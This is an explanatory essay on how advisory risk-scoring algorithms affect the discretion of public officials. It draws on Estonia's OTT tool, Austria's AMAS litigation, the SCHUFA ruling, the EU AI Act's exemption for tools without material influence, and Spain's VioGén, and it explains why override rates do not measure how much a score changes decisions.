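# Advisory algorithms and official discretion in public administration

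## What is a supplementary indicator, and what discretion is it supposed to leave intact?

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help officials make decisions about individual cases, such as which reports of child neglect to look into, how much support a jobseeker needs, and which benefit claims to check for fraud. Most of these tools produce a score, a category or a suggested action, which an official reads together with the rest of the file before making the decision. Agencies tend to describe this output as one input among several.

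A supplementary indicator is an algorithm's output that an official may weigh with other information and has no duty to follow. Some indicators give only a level of risk. Others recommend an action, such as "investigate", and an official who does something else overrides the recommendation. An agency that calls its tool supplementary is claiming that its staff still have their discretion.

### Why frontline officials have discretion

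Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful options in a particular case. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Harmonization in Multi-Level Governance Welfare Practices* (Petroons, Brotcorne and colleagues, 2025) defines it slightly more loosely, as officials' freedom in interpreting and implementing regulations. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) compares how lawyers and other disciplines use the word and finds that the concept has many facets. For advisory tools, the most important distinction is between formal discretion, which the rules grant, and actual discretion, which the official can exercise in practice. A caseworker whose statute lets her grant or refuse a benefit has formal discretion, but she may have very little actual discretion if she has four minutes per file and a supervisor who queries every refusal.

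The standard account of why frontline staff have discretion is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and counter clerks, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or sanctions. However detailed the rules, they keep meeting cases that legislators did not foresee, and someone has to decide whether an applicant is employable or whether parents are really unwilling to pay. Lipsky wrote that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

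Chang and Brewer (2022) read Lipsky as seeing discretion as an inevitable product of coping with administrative dilemmas, rather than of officials pursuing their own agendas. This is awkward for advisory tools. If officials improvise because they have too many cases and too little time, they will welcome a ready-made estimate as a shortcut.

### How computers moved some of it elsewhere

Dutch student grants once depended on officials who knew many of the students. The officials judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, guessed at the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this work changed after the first computers arrived in the mid-1960s. At first the machines only stored data and printed letters. But automating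 each step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A letter template requires fixed categories of decision, which require a standard assessment based on a fixed set of facts.

By the early 1980s the officer could accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Formally he still assessed the application, but in practice he pressed a button. A 1986 statute then specified the whole assessment in detail, after which clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. Bovens and Zouridis remark that nobody openly debated whether the change was desirable.

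The middle stage is a screen-level bureaucracy, and the end stage is a system-level bureaucracy, in which a person looks at a case only if the citizen objects. In the end stage, discretion passes to the designers and legal staff who turn a statute into code and must decide what its vague terms mean. For instance, the designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

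The argument concerns large agencies that process thousands of cases under "if this, then that" laws, and those who made it left open whether policing, nursing or teaching would change in the same way. Other researchers have since disagreed about how far it generalises. Petroons and colleagues review both the "curtailment thesis", that automation shrinks officials' discretion, and the "enablement thesis", that officials find new ways to use it, for instance by using other methods alongside the official software so that they can still treat clients individually.

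Supplementary indicators seem to be used mostly where the law sets out aims for officials to weigh and is hard to turn into a decision tree. Designers of these tools do not code the decision itself, but they choose what the model predicts, over what period, and the threshold for "high risk".

### The forms an output takes, and where it enters a case

Suppose a model estimates that a newly registered jobseeker has a 36 per cent chance of finding work. A score shows this number directly. A category replaces it with a label such as "very low", which the counsellor can act on without asking what 36 per cent means. A ranked list orders the whole caseload by the number but doesn't show how far apart two neighbours are. A flag marks only the people beyond some cut-off. A recommendation specifies an action, such as monthly meetings or a training course. Drafted text gives the counsellor a finished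 plan or letter, which they can edit or use as it is. Further along this series, the software does more of the official's work and usually shows less of the estimate's uncertainty.

The stage at which an output is used matters as much as its form. An output can help to select the case, assess it, or choose the action. Selection is easy to overlook because it happens before the official has a case to decide. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia's *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024) mentions systems in which the computer determines whether it can settle a matter, such as a tax refund claim, or has to pass it to an official. The official may have full discretion over the cases that reach her but none over the rest.

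Whether a tool is advisory depends on what happens when the official does nothing or disagrees, not on the tool's form or where it enters the process. An advisory output has no effect until the official acts. A default takes effect unless she steps in. A binding output takes effect whatever she thinks, and only an appeal or objection can undo it. The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s had something close to a default, and after 1986 the output was binding on the staff. Labels are a poor guide, since an agency can call an output advisory and still build the software so that agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation.

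### OTT, a tool for Estonian employment counsellors

The jobseeker with the 36 per cent chance is an example from the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, the country's public employment service. The fund developed a tool called OTT with the University of Tartu and the software company Nortal, piloted it in five offices from February to September 2020, and opened it to all counsellors that October. The screen shown in *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) displays a 36 per cent probability of moving into employment, labelled "very low"; an 18 per cent probability of later returning to unemployment; and the main factors behind the assessment. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the fund trained it on five years of records about unemployed people.

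Public accounts differ on what the first number predicts. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) describes it as the likelihood of finding work in six months, while the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia describes it as the likelihood of finding work during the year. A counsellor would want to know which period applies, because a person with a 36 per cent chance of finding work within six months is in a better position than one with the same chance within twelve.

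The counsellor still has plenty to decide. According to Leinuste, the tool helps her choose between online, telephone and face-to-face meetings, set how often to meet, consider interventions, and plan her own workload, and "nothing will be decided solely based on the model output". She must also give feedback on the estimate, and has until the 65th day of the person's registration to do so. However, counsellors in the tier with the lightest cases had 220 to 320 clients each and only about 20 minutes to counsel each one.

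Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler), who is both constitutional watchdog and ombudsman, examined the arrangement. Her letter to the fund, *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), describes visits to two offices in late 2024, where she and her advisers watched ten members of staff counsel 18 people. She concluded that the counsellor always takes the final decision and that using OTT does not violate clients' fundamental rights. The letter is decent evidence about formal discretion but thin evidence about actual discretion, because it includes no count of how often counsellors' plans departed from what the estimate pointed to and no comparison with what counsellors would have done without it.

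Some counsellors evidently exercised their discretion by making little use of the tool. The OECD's *OTT2* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policy initiatives, reports that the fund found newer staff more likely than experienced colleagues to use the first version. The fund had not involved counsellors enough in developing that version, and distrust followed.

The 2020 tool made a single assessment when a person registered. The second version, OTT2, updates the estimate as circumstances change, for example when someone finishes a course or misses an assigned activity, and shows how the main factors shift over time. The fund retrains the model periodically, and the model does not change between retrainings. By the fund's own figures, the first version was over 95 per cent accurate and the second should exceed 98 per cent. The OECD's entry does not define accuracy, which could mean several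 things for a tool that outputs a probability.

OTT2 came with a service change that probably matters more for discretion than the better screen. The fund scheduled a pilot, to start in April 2026, that ends mandatory counselling for the roughly 20 per cent of newly registered jobseekers whom the model rates as lowest risk. Counsellors still weigh the estimate for everyone else, but for this group it determines, at least by default, whether the person has to meet a counsellor at all. Whoever set the cut-off has made the judgement that counsellors used to make in the first meeting. It is not clear from the OECD's description whether a counsellor may still call such a person in.

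Parliament may soon loosen the duty more widely. A bill would end monthly counselling for many jobseekers from January 2027 but increase it for young people and those with reduced work ability, according to ERR News' *Bill would end monthly counseling requirement for many unemployed Estonians*. The article does not mention OTT, so it is not evidence that a score would select the people the bill exempts.

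### Why agencies keep the tool advisory

The law is one reason an agency may keep its tool advisory. Estonia's legislature lets authorities automate decisions in only a few areas, such as tax administration and border control, and many legal systems restrict decisions made without a human. The Õiguskantsler warned the fund that stricter duties under the European Union's AI Act would apply if OTT began to make automated decisions as well as support human ones. However, a system can still fall into the Act's high-risk class, to which those duties apply, even when a human makes the decision.

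A second reason is that officials have information the model lacks. Clients often talk about their health during counselling, and the Õiguskantsler notes that these disclosures are not included in OTT's data, though the counsellor is free to act on them. *Augmenting public sector data-driven decision support systems with expert knowledge*, a University of Tartu thesis on OTT, points out that systems that learn only from past data struggle with problems that call for an expert's rules of thumb. The thesis tries to add such knowledge to the model, which would reduce the counsellor's advantage to the extent that it succeeds.

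OTT also raises concerns about legitimacy. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office found no specific tools for detecting bias in OTT and no mechanism for telling clients that AI had supported a decision about them. No case of discrimination had come to light, which the tool's owner attributed to a human making the final decision. But human review is only a limited safeguard, because a counsellor corrects a biased estimate only if she notices the bias and departs from the estimate. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated output despite contrary evidence, makes both less likely.

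Experts also told the same office that OTT had been more precise than counsellors in some comparisons, and that this raised the question of whether a machine should decide. But the counsellor's job is to choose what support, if any, a person needs, and a more accurate forecast does not settle that. Someone with a 36 per cent chance of finding work may need a language course, weekly meetings or to be left alone.

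### Is the discretion worth keeping?

Petroons and colleagues cite Lipsky's view that good service depends on discretion, but also work that treats discretion as a threat to equal treatment. The old Dutch grants office illustrates that threat. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Two students in the same position could get different grants depending on which official assessed them and what that official noticed.

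Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could lower a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system, the law no longer allowed such reductions, and the collection agency had no way to make them. Bovens and Zouridis call this arbitrariness too, caused by excessive rigidity.

An advisory tool seems to offer a common benchmark while letting officials depart from it in unusual cases. Belgium tried something like this with REDI, a rule-based calculator of how much money a household needs for a decent life. Local welfare centres could decide how to enter income and expenses, and could depart from the result. Petroons and colleagues presented five hypothetical cases to respondents from 344 centres and compared users of REDI with non-users. Users were more inclined to grant monthly support, and in higher amounts, but decisions still varied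 between centres. It is hard to attribute all of the difference between users and non-users to the calculator, because until the end of 2024 the federal government fully reimbursed support that centres granted using REDI. Much of the remaining variation also reflects local policy rather than an official's judgement of a particular family.

So how much decisions vary does not prove whether officials are using their own judgement. A more direct test is whether officials could decide against the tool's advice and whether they in fact do so for reasons of their own. The first part covers their authority, time and information, as well as what happens to those who disagree. The second part is needed because an outsider cannot distinguish a freedom that nobody ever uses from no freedom. An official who always follows the tool may have agreed with it every time or may have stopped reading the files,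 and one who often departs from it may only be clearing a backlog. An official who overrides the tool out of prejudice would also pass, since the test covers whether officials have discretion, not whether they use it well.

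## When does the law still count the official as the one who decides?

An official has actual discretion if she could decide against a tool's advice and sometimes does so for reasons of her own. Judges and legislators have had to turn that idea into rules they can apply to a case file, and they have done so in different ways. In English administrative law, the test is whether the official kept an open mind. In European data protection law, it is how heavily the decision relied on the tool's score. The EU's AI Act starts from the maker's intended purpose for the tool.

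Much of the law on automated decisions stops applying once a human counts as the decision-maker. If the tool counts as the decision-maker, the agency may need a specific legal basis for using it and may have to explain its logic to the people it scores. The agency can often avoid both duties when an official counts as the decision-maker, so it has a reason to call the tool advisory whether or not that is accurate.

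### Fettering and dictation

English judges were dealing with officials who declined to use their legal discretion long before those officials had risk scores. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost just under £20 each. The Board of Trade could pay investment grants at its discretion, but its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords upheld its refusal to pay. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, but it unlawfully fetters its discretion if it will not listen to "anyone with something new to say".

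In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of rejecting such applications if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, and he had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. Lawyers call this acting under dictation.

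Marion Oswald (2018) argues in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* that these old rules, reinterpreted, can govern officials who use algorithms. The rule on fettering applies to algorithms fairly easily. A risk score, like the £25 limit, condenses many cases into a shortcut, and an agency may tell its staff to follow the shortcut in ordinary cases. But if a child protection worker sees a high score for a family and then learns that the earlier reports behind it all came from a relative in a custody dispute, she has learned something new and must be free to act on it. An agency that insists on a visit to every family above the cut-off, whatever the worker has learned, has probably fettered its discretion.

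The rule against dictation applies less closely to a model, because the agriculture minister had a view of his own and a model does not. But an official who treats the label "high risk" as final has let the model's designers make her decision, although no statute has authorised them to make it and they may work for a private supplier.

The law also requires officials to weigh relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. This is hard for an official who does not know what went into the score. She may count a parent's old conviction twice, once in the score and once from the file, or assume that the score includes something it omits.

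All of these rules concern what the official really did, which is hard to prove because a closed mind leaves little evidence. A judge usually sees the policy, the decision letter and perhaps a statement from the official, and an agency can easily add a standard sentence saying that the official considered all the circumstances. The rules also depend on people bringing claims, which they are unlikely to do if they do not know that a score existed.

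### Article 22 and the score that is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate characteristics such as someone's work performance, health or reliability. The article allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them and contains safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

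The word "solely" seemed to let agencies avoid the rule easily by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this much harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the figure to lenders, but does not itself grant or refuse loans. According to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, lenders consider the score along with other factors but usually refuse credit when it is low. Formally, then, the score was a supplementary indicator.

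Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), reproduces the reasoning at length in a judgment on jobseekers. The Court of Justice took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation plainly did.
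3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It did, because lenders drew strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

At the second step, the Court asked whether a machine alone had produced the *score*, not whether a machine alone had produced the bank's refusal. A loan officer who reads the file and signs the letter therefore makes no difference at that step. Her role matters only at the third step, which concerns how far the score guided her.

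The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants unable to get an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, adds that the ruling ended a long doctrinal debate by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains.

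It remains unclear how strongly a decision must draw on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. Refusing people with low scores in "almost all cases" evidently suffices, but the Court gave no lower limit, and courts are still working on the question. Datenschutz Bayern (2025), a newsletter from the Bavarian data protection authority, lists a July 2025 order by a Munich court on when a credit score counts as an automated decision. Agreement with a score also does not show that the score influenced the decision. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might have refused the same people without it, because it can see the same unpaid debts. Measuring influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the score, which the Court did not ask for.

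Another doubt mattered especially for public agencies. SCHUFA produced the score and someone else used it, but an employment service often does both. The gap in protection looks smaller there, since one body could explain both the score and the decision. Austria's courts had to address this issue.

### Five years of litigation over AMAS

AMAS (from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system") was a tool much like Estonia's OTT. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, started work on it in 2016. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, it estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The inputs were age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. AMAS used the estimate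 to place each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not expensive specialised training. The AMS planned to require advisers to use AMAS from 1 January 2021. The adviser would discuss the estimate with the jobseeker and then decide the group herself. The adviser would also record any disagreement the jobseeker had with her assessment.

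In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a proper legal basis by then. It objected mainly that the employment service statute did not authorise profiling, which creates new information about a person from data the agency already holds. It also saw a breach of Article 22. The authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it regarded those guidelines as non-binding and therefore not open to outside review, and it could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone.

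The first reversal came in December 2020, when the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. Under the guidelines, advisers had to discuss the score, record disagreement and decide, and the court thought this was enough intervention. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that whether the processing was lawful was a separate question from whether the AMS made sure its staff used it lawfully, and that only the first was before it, which made advisers' actual practice legally irrelevant.

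The supreme court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for *SCHUFA* and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. It sided with the AMS on the authority's main objection, holding that job counselling is a service, not an exercise of official power, and that the statute described the task and the permitted data clearly enough. But it overturned the lower court on Article 22. The advisers' final say could not settle the matter, because the banks in *SCHUFA* had the final say too. The court applied *SCHUFA* even though the AMS produced and used its own score.

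The judgment also distinguishes between relying exclusively on a score and treating it as decisive, which agencies tend to conflate. The lower court had found that guidelines and training would stop advisers from adopting the score unquestioningly. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that this might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on AMAS, but not that it ruled out AMAS being *decisive*. An adviser can hold an interview, read the file, consider both and still reach the result the score indicated nearly every time.

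Nobody had established whether this was so. The lower court had made no findings on which other factors counted, how much, or how advisers were supposed to use the figure, so the case went back for a hearing. The answer mattered because the employment service statute evidently contained no provision authorising an automated decision. If AMAS made one, the AMS would have needed another sufficient legal basis.

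On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found no breach and annulled the ban again. This time it accepted the *SCHUFA* test and held that AMAS was not decisive.

### What the last court relied on

PPC Land quotes the court as finding that a personal interview always came before the assessment, and that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in each individual case. Several other findings supported this:

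- The AMS trained advisers to assess people independently and to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. AMAS recorded education on a scale with only three points.
- Advisers could see an explanation of each classification, and each regional office had an AMAS representative who checked whether a doubtful result was plausible.
- Once an adviser corrected a value, the software could not overwrite the correction.
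- Offices monitored the corrections so that they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the output.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in public administration, lists much the same safeguards and describes the tool as a "second opinion". The list would make a reasonable checklist for an agency that wants its tool to stay advisory, though some items are worth more than others. The software protected corrections, and an adviser could learn things in a conversation that the model didn't measure, which gave her good reasons to depart from the score. Those are facts about how the system worked, whereas the training and the duty to deviate are facts about what the AMS told people to do.

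These accounts include no figure for how often advisers changed a classification, though the monitoring should have produced one. According to PPC Land, the court instead said it saw no indications that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. That wording is natural for a system that had run only as a pilot, but it means the court was largely predicting how advisers would behave.

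The data protection authority had already responded to this kind of reasoning by citing expert reports of automation bias. If advisers are prone to that bias, telling them to think independently may not achieve much. The court, however, considered the AMS's preventive and corrective measures sufficient. One could also object that the court misplaced the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it processes data lawfully, as the Court of Justice repeated in *SCHUFA*, and an absence of signs to the contrary is weak evidence that it does.

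Some months before the ruling, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) argued in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that such systems pose significant risks to data protection, transparency and procedural fairness. A human final decision does not remove these risks, since an adviser can sincerely exercise judgement on a score that neither she nor the jobseeker understands. *When is a decision automated?* argues that the legal category itself is at fault. Most real systems assist officials and do not replace them, so a law that depends on whether a decision was automated will keep missing them. The article proposes a taxonomy of systems that lawyers could use to work out which fundamental rights each one affects.

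The court did not permit an ordinary appeal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Austrian law allows six weeks for that, and there is no public sign that the authority did so. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the court had finally annulled the ban.

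The victory had little practical effect. Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS, but VOL.AT reports that the project has ended and that the AMS had to delete all its AMAS data when the system was banned. If that data included the record of advisers' corrections, nobody can now check whether the court's prediction was correct.

### After AMAS

The supreme court's reading of *SCHUFA* still applies, although the tool is no longer in use. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied it in the case of a man who wanted a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had considered it enough that such scores generally affect how customers are treated. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed and required a finding that a particular decision about the man was actually made, that the score guided it, and that it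 significantly affected him.

This fits a test of actual practice, but it makes it harder for the person concerned to exercise their rights. They have a right to learn the logic behind a score only if the score decisively guided a decision about them, and they may need to know something about its role to show that it did. Someone an official passed over for training may not even know there was a decision.

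Austria may also make more use of the exception for decisions that a law authorises. epicenter.works' *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), an open letter by a digital rights group, criticises a bill due before parliament this autumn that would let authorities issue fully automated written decisions without a human approving them first. The bill would probably not cover a tool like AMAS, because job counselling does not end in a formal decision of that kind. But an authority that could lawfully automate a formal decision would have less need to claim that an official made it.

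### The AI Act's exemption for tools without material influence

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool rather than the individual decision. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. Makers and users of high-risk systems have duties of documentation, testing and human oversight.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming applications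 by date would qualify. An agency might hope that a supplementary indicator would also qualify as preparatory work.

Most of the indicators discussed so far would not qualify for the exemption, because it never covers a listed system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS met that definition. Estimating how a particular person will fare in the labour market is more or less what profiling means. An agency using such a tool therefore cannot claim the exemption by arguing that officials give the score little weight. It could still argue that the tool's use is not on the list, or that the tool is not an AI system at all. The second argument might work for a calculator built on rules that people wrote, such as Belgium's REDI.

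Nor can the agency rely on having a human in the process, since the Act requires human oversight *of* high-risk systems.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. As of early October, it does not seem to have adopted a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

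Under the draft, classification depends heavily on the tool's intended purpose, which means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider makes the assessment, and national authorities supervise it. The European Commission writes that it is not enough for a provider to say that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples or general presentation promote those uses. For example, a supplier could not avoid high-risk classification by writing "for information only" in its terms of service if it also advertised how many benefit claims its product settles per hour.

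This test is stricter, but it still assesses the tool's label. The draft distinguishes a tool's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. If a tool's documents consistently describe it as an aid to preparation, but hurried staff adopt every output, then under the draft the staff are arguably misusing a correctly classified tool. The draft also says that an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it changes a tool's intended purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk, but it is not obvious whether a habit among caseworkers amounts to such a change.

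The European Commission notes that the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. For systems already in service before August 2026, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the systems' design.

### Tests in Britain, Canada and the United States

Other countries have written tests that differ in how much they rely on the human's presence.

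| Test | When it applies | What it asks of the official | What a checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision with no "meaningful human involvement" | Involvement in taking the decision that is meaningful, a term ministers may define further | Among other things, how far profiling produced the decision |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department uses technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | The directive applies whoever decides, but a human must take the final decision at the two highest impact levels | An impact assessment that the department completes |
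| United States, OMB memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | An output is a "principal basis" for a federal decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety | An official may take the decision and the tool can still count as high-impact | The agency's own determination about the use |
| Wisconsin, *State v. Loomis* (2016) | A judge considers a risk score when sentencing | The score may not be determinative, and other factors must independently support the sentence | The reasons the judge gives |

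The British test, the closest to *SCHUFA* in spirit, is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. An official who signs whatever the screen shows should fail the test. But the Court of Justice treated the score itself as a decision, while the British Act's test concerns human involvement in the decision that follows. UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but need not follow it. If they find that the involvement was meaningful, the Act's safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest the decision before a human, do not apply.

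Canada's directive mostly avoids the problem. It covers tools that assist an official as well as tools that replace one, so a department gains nothing at the outset by calling its tool advisory. The impact level varies with factors such as the effect on people's rights and how easily that effect can be reversed. This seems the most practical of the four designs, since nobody has to measure influence before the protections start. But the directive can't be used to determine whether officials have discretion, and it binds only federal departments, while provinces run child protection.

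The American "principal basis" test seems to concern how officials use an algorithm's output in practice. An output could be the principal basis for a decision that an official signs, or just one of many things she reads. The test comes from a memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies and leaves them to judge their own uses. An agency that has never compared decisions made with and without the output would have to guess whether it is the principal basis. The memorandum does not bind the state and county offices that handle most American welfare and child protection cases.

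In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a judge's own account of how an algorithm had influenced his sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge referred to Loomis's scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The court rejected the challenge, noting that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The judge had also explained that he used the scores to corroborate his findings and would have passed the same sentence without them.

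That last statement is the right kind of claim because it compares the judge's decision with the one he would have made without seeing the scores. But he was in a poor position to know, since few people can reliably say what they would have thought if they had not read something. Requiring judges to state independent reasons has some value because it forces them to look for such reasons, but a judge who starts from the score can usually find other facts in the file that support it.

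### Label and practice

AMAS is a useful case for applying all these tests because its design is well documented. Canada's directive would have covered it from the first day. If its use was on the AI Act's high-risk list, its profiling would have ruled out the Act's exemption. Neither result depends on what advisers did. Under the "principal basis" test, the AMS would have assessed itself and could easily have concluded that the interview was the main basis. Advisers would have satisfied the reasoning in *Loomis* by recording other grounds for their choice of group.

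Only three of the tests depend on what an official does in a particular case: the rule against fettering, the *SCHUFA* test as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied it, and the British requirement of meaningful involvement. The Federal Administrative Court's 2020 ruling is the clearest example of a test based on how the official's role is described, since the court treated written guidelines as conclusive and declined to consider whether anyone would follow them. The Commission's draft takes less on trust but still relies on documents, and in *Loomis* the court relied on the judge's own explanation.

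A test of practice, however, depends on the quality of the evidence before the court. In 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked what role the score really played. In 2025 the lower court answered mainly by citing guidelines, training and controls. It had accepted the same kind of evidence in 2020, but this time it had more of it and examined it more closely. Its result may well be right, but confirming that would have required measuring how much seeing the score changed advisers' decisions.

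## How far do officials' decisions move when they see the output?

Nobody measured how much AMAS changed advisers' decisions. People often use the override rate instead, which is the share of cases in which officials depart from the tool's recommendation, but this rate leaves out what the officials would have decided anyway. Critics are therefore wrong to take a low rate as proof that the software is in charge, and an agency would be wrong to present a high one as proof that its staff think for themselves.

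### Why an override rate does not measure influence

Suppose two benefit offices each handle 1,000 cases with a tool that recommends either "investigate" or "do not investigate". Officials in each office depart from the recommendation in 50 cases, an override rate of 5 per cent. Without the tool, officials' decisions would have matched its recommendations in 850 cases in the first office and 950 in the second.

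In the first office, agreement with the tool rose from 850 cases to 950, so seeing the output changed at least 100 decisions. The second office had no net shift. The 100 is a minimum because officials can also move away from a recommendation, for instance when it looks absurd and they recheck the file. If 20 decisions in the first office moved away from the tool, then 120 must have moved towards it, for a total of 140 changed decisions. At most, the first office could have changed 200 decisions, and the second could have changed 100, 50 in each direction.

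So the net influence of an output is:

*agreement when officials see the output − agreement when they do not*

The override rate gives only the first of these terms. The second is not in any case file, because an official who has seen a score cannot decide the same case again without having seen it. Researchers have to estimate it, ideally by hiding the output in a random selection of cases. Sometimes they can instead use a technical fault or a staggered launch that left some cases without the output. They can also ask officials to record their own view before seeing the output, though officials who have committed to a view in writing may be slower to change their minds. Comparing decisions before and after a launch is the easiest method but usually the weakest, since the caseload, staff and budget may have changed too.

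Many supplementary indicators have no override rate. When Estonia's OTT shows 36 per cent, for example, the figure can influence the counsellor, but no number of meetings would count as overriding it.

### Spain's 95 per cent

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how it worked at the time. An officer went through an online form with the woman reporting the abuse and marked each item as present or absent. The latest published version of the form had 39 items. A formula turned the answers into a level of risk, and each level came with a set of protective measures. Officers checked on the woman discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels, and at the highest they could give her an alarm button, track the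 man's movements or guard her house.

The usual claim is that officers keep the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit by a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, credits the figure to work by Zurita Bayona from 2014. AlgorithmWatch also attributes it to a 2014 study, so these two seemingly independent sources probably rest on the same measurement, now twelve years old. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes a figure of "about 95%" to Spanish officials, who may have counted again or repeated the old number.

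The 95 per cent figure describes earlier versions of the system, which has changed at least twice since 2014. In March 2019 the police adopted a new form with a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which could raise the overall risk level automatically. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled as a result. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness.

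Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* infers from the 95 per cent figure, and from protection depending on the result, that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". This may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it. The officer supplies most of what goes into the formula. If she thinks the man is dangerous because he is jealous, has used a weapon and has threatened the children, she can mark the matching items on the form, and the formula will tend to agree with her. Spain's officers could resemble the second office in the example, with high agreement and little net shift. AlgorithmWatch also mentions that officers can raise a score they think too low, but not that they can lower one. If they could only raise scores, an officer who thought a score too high could not register her disagreement.

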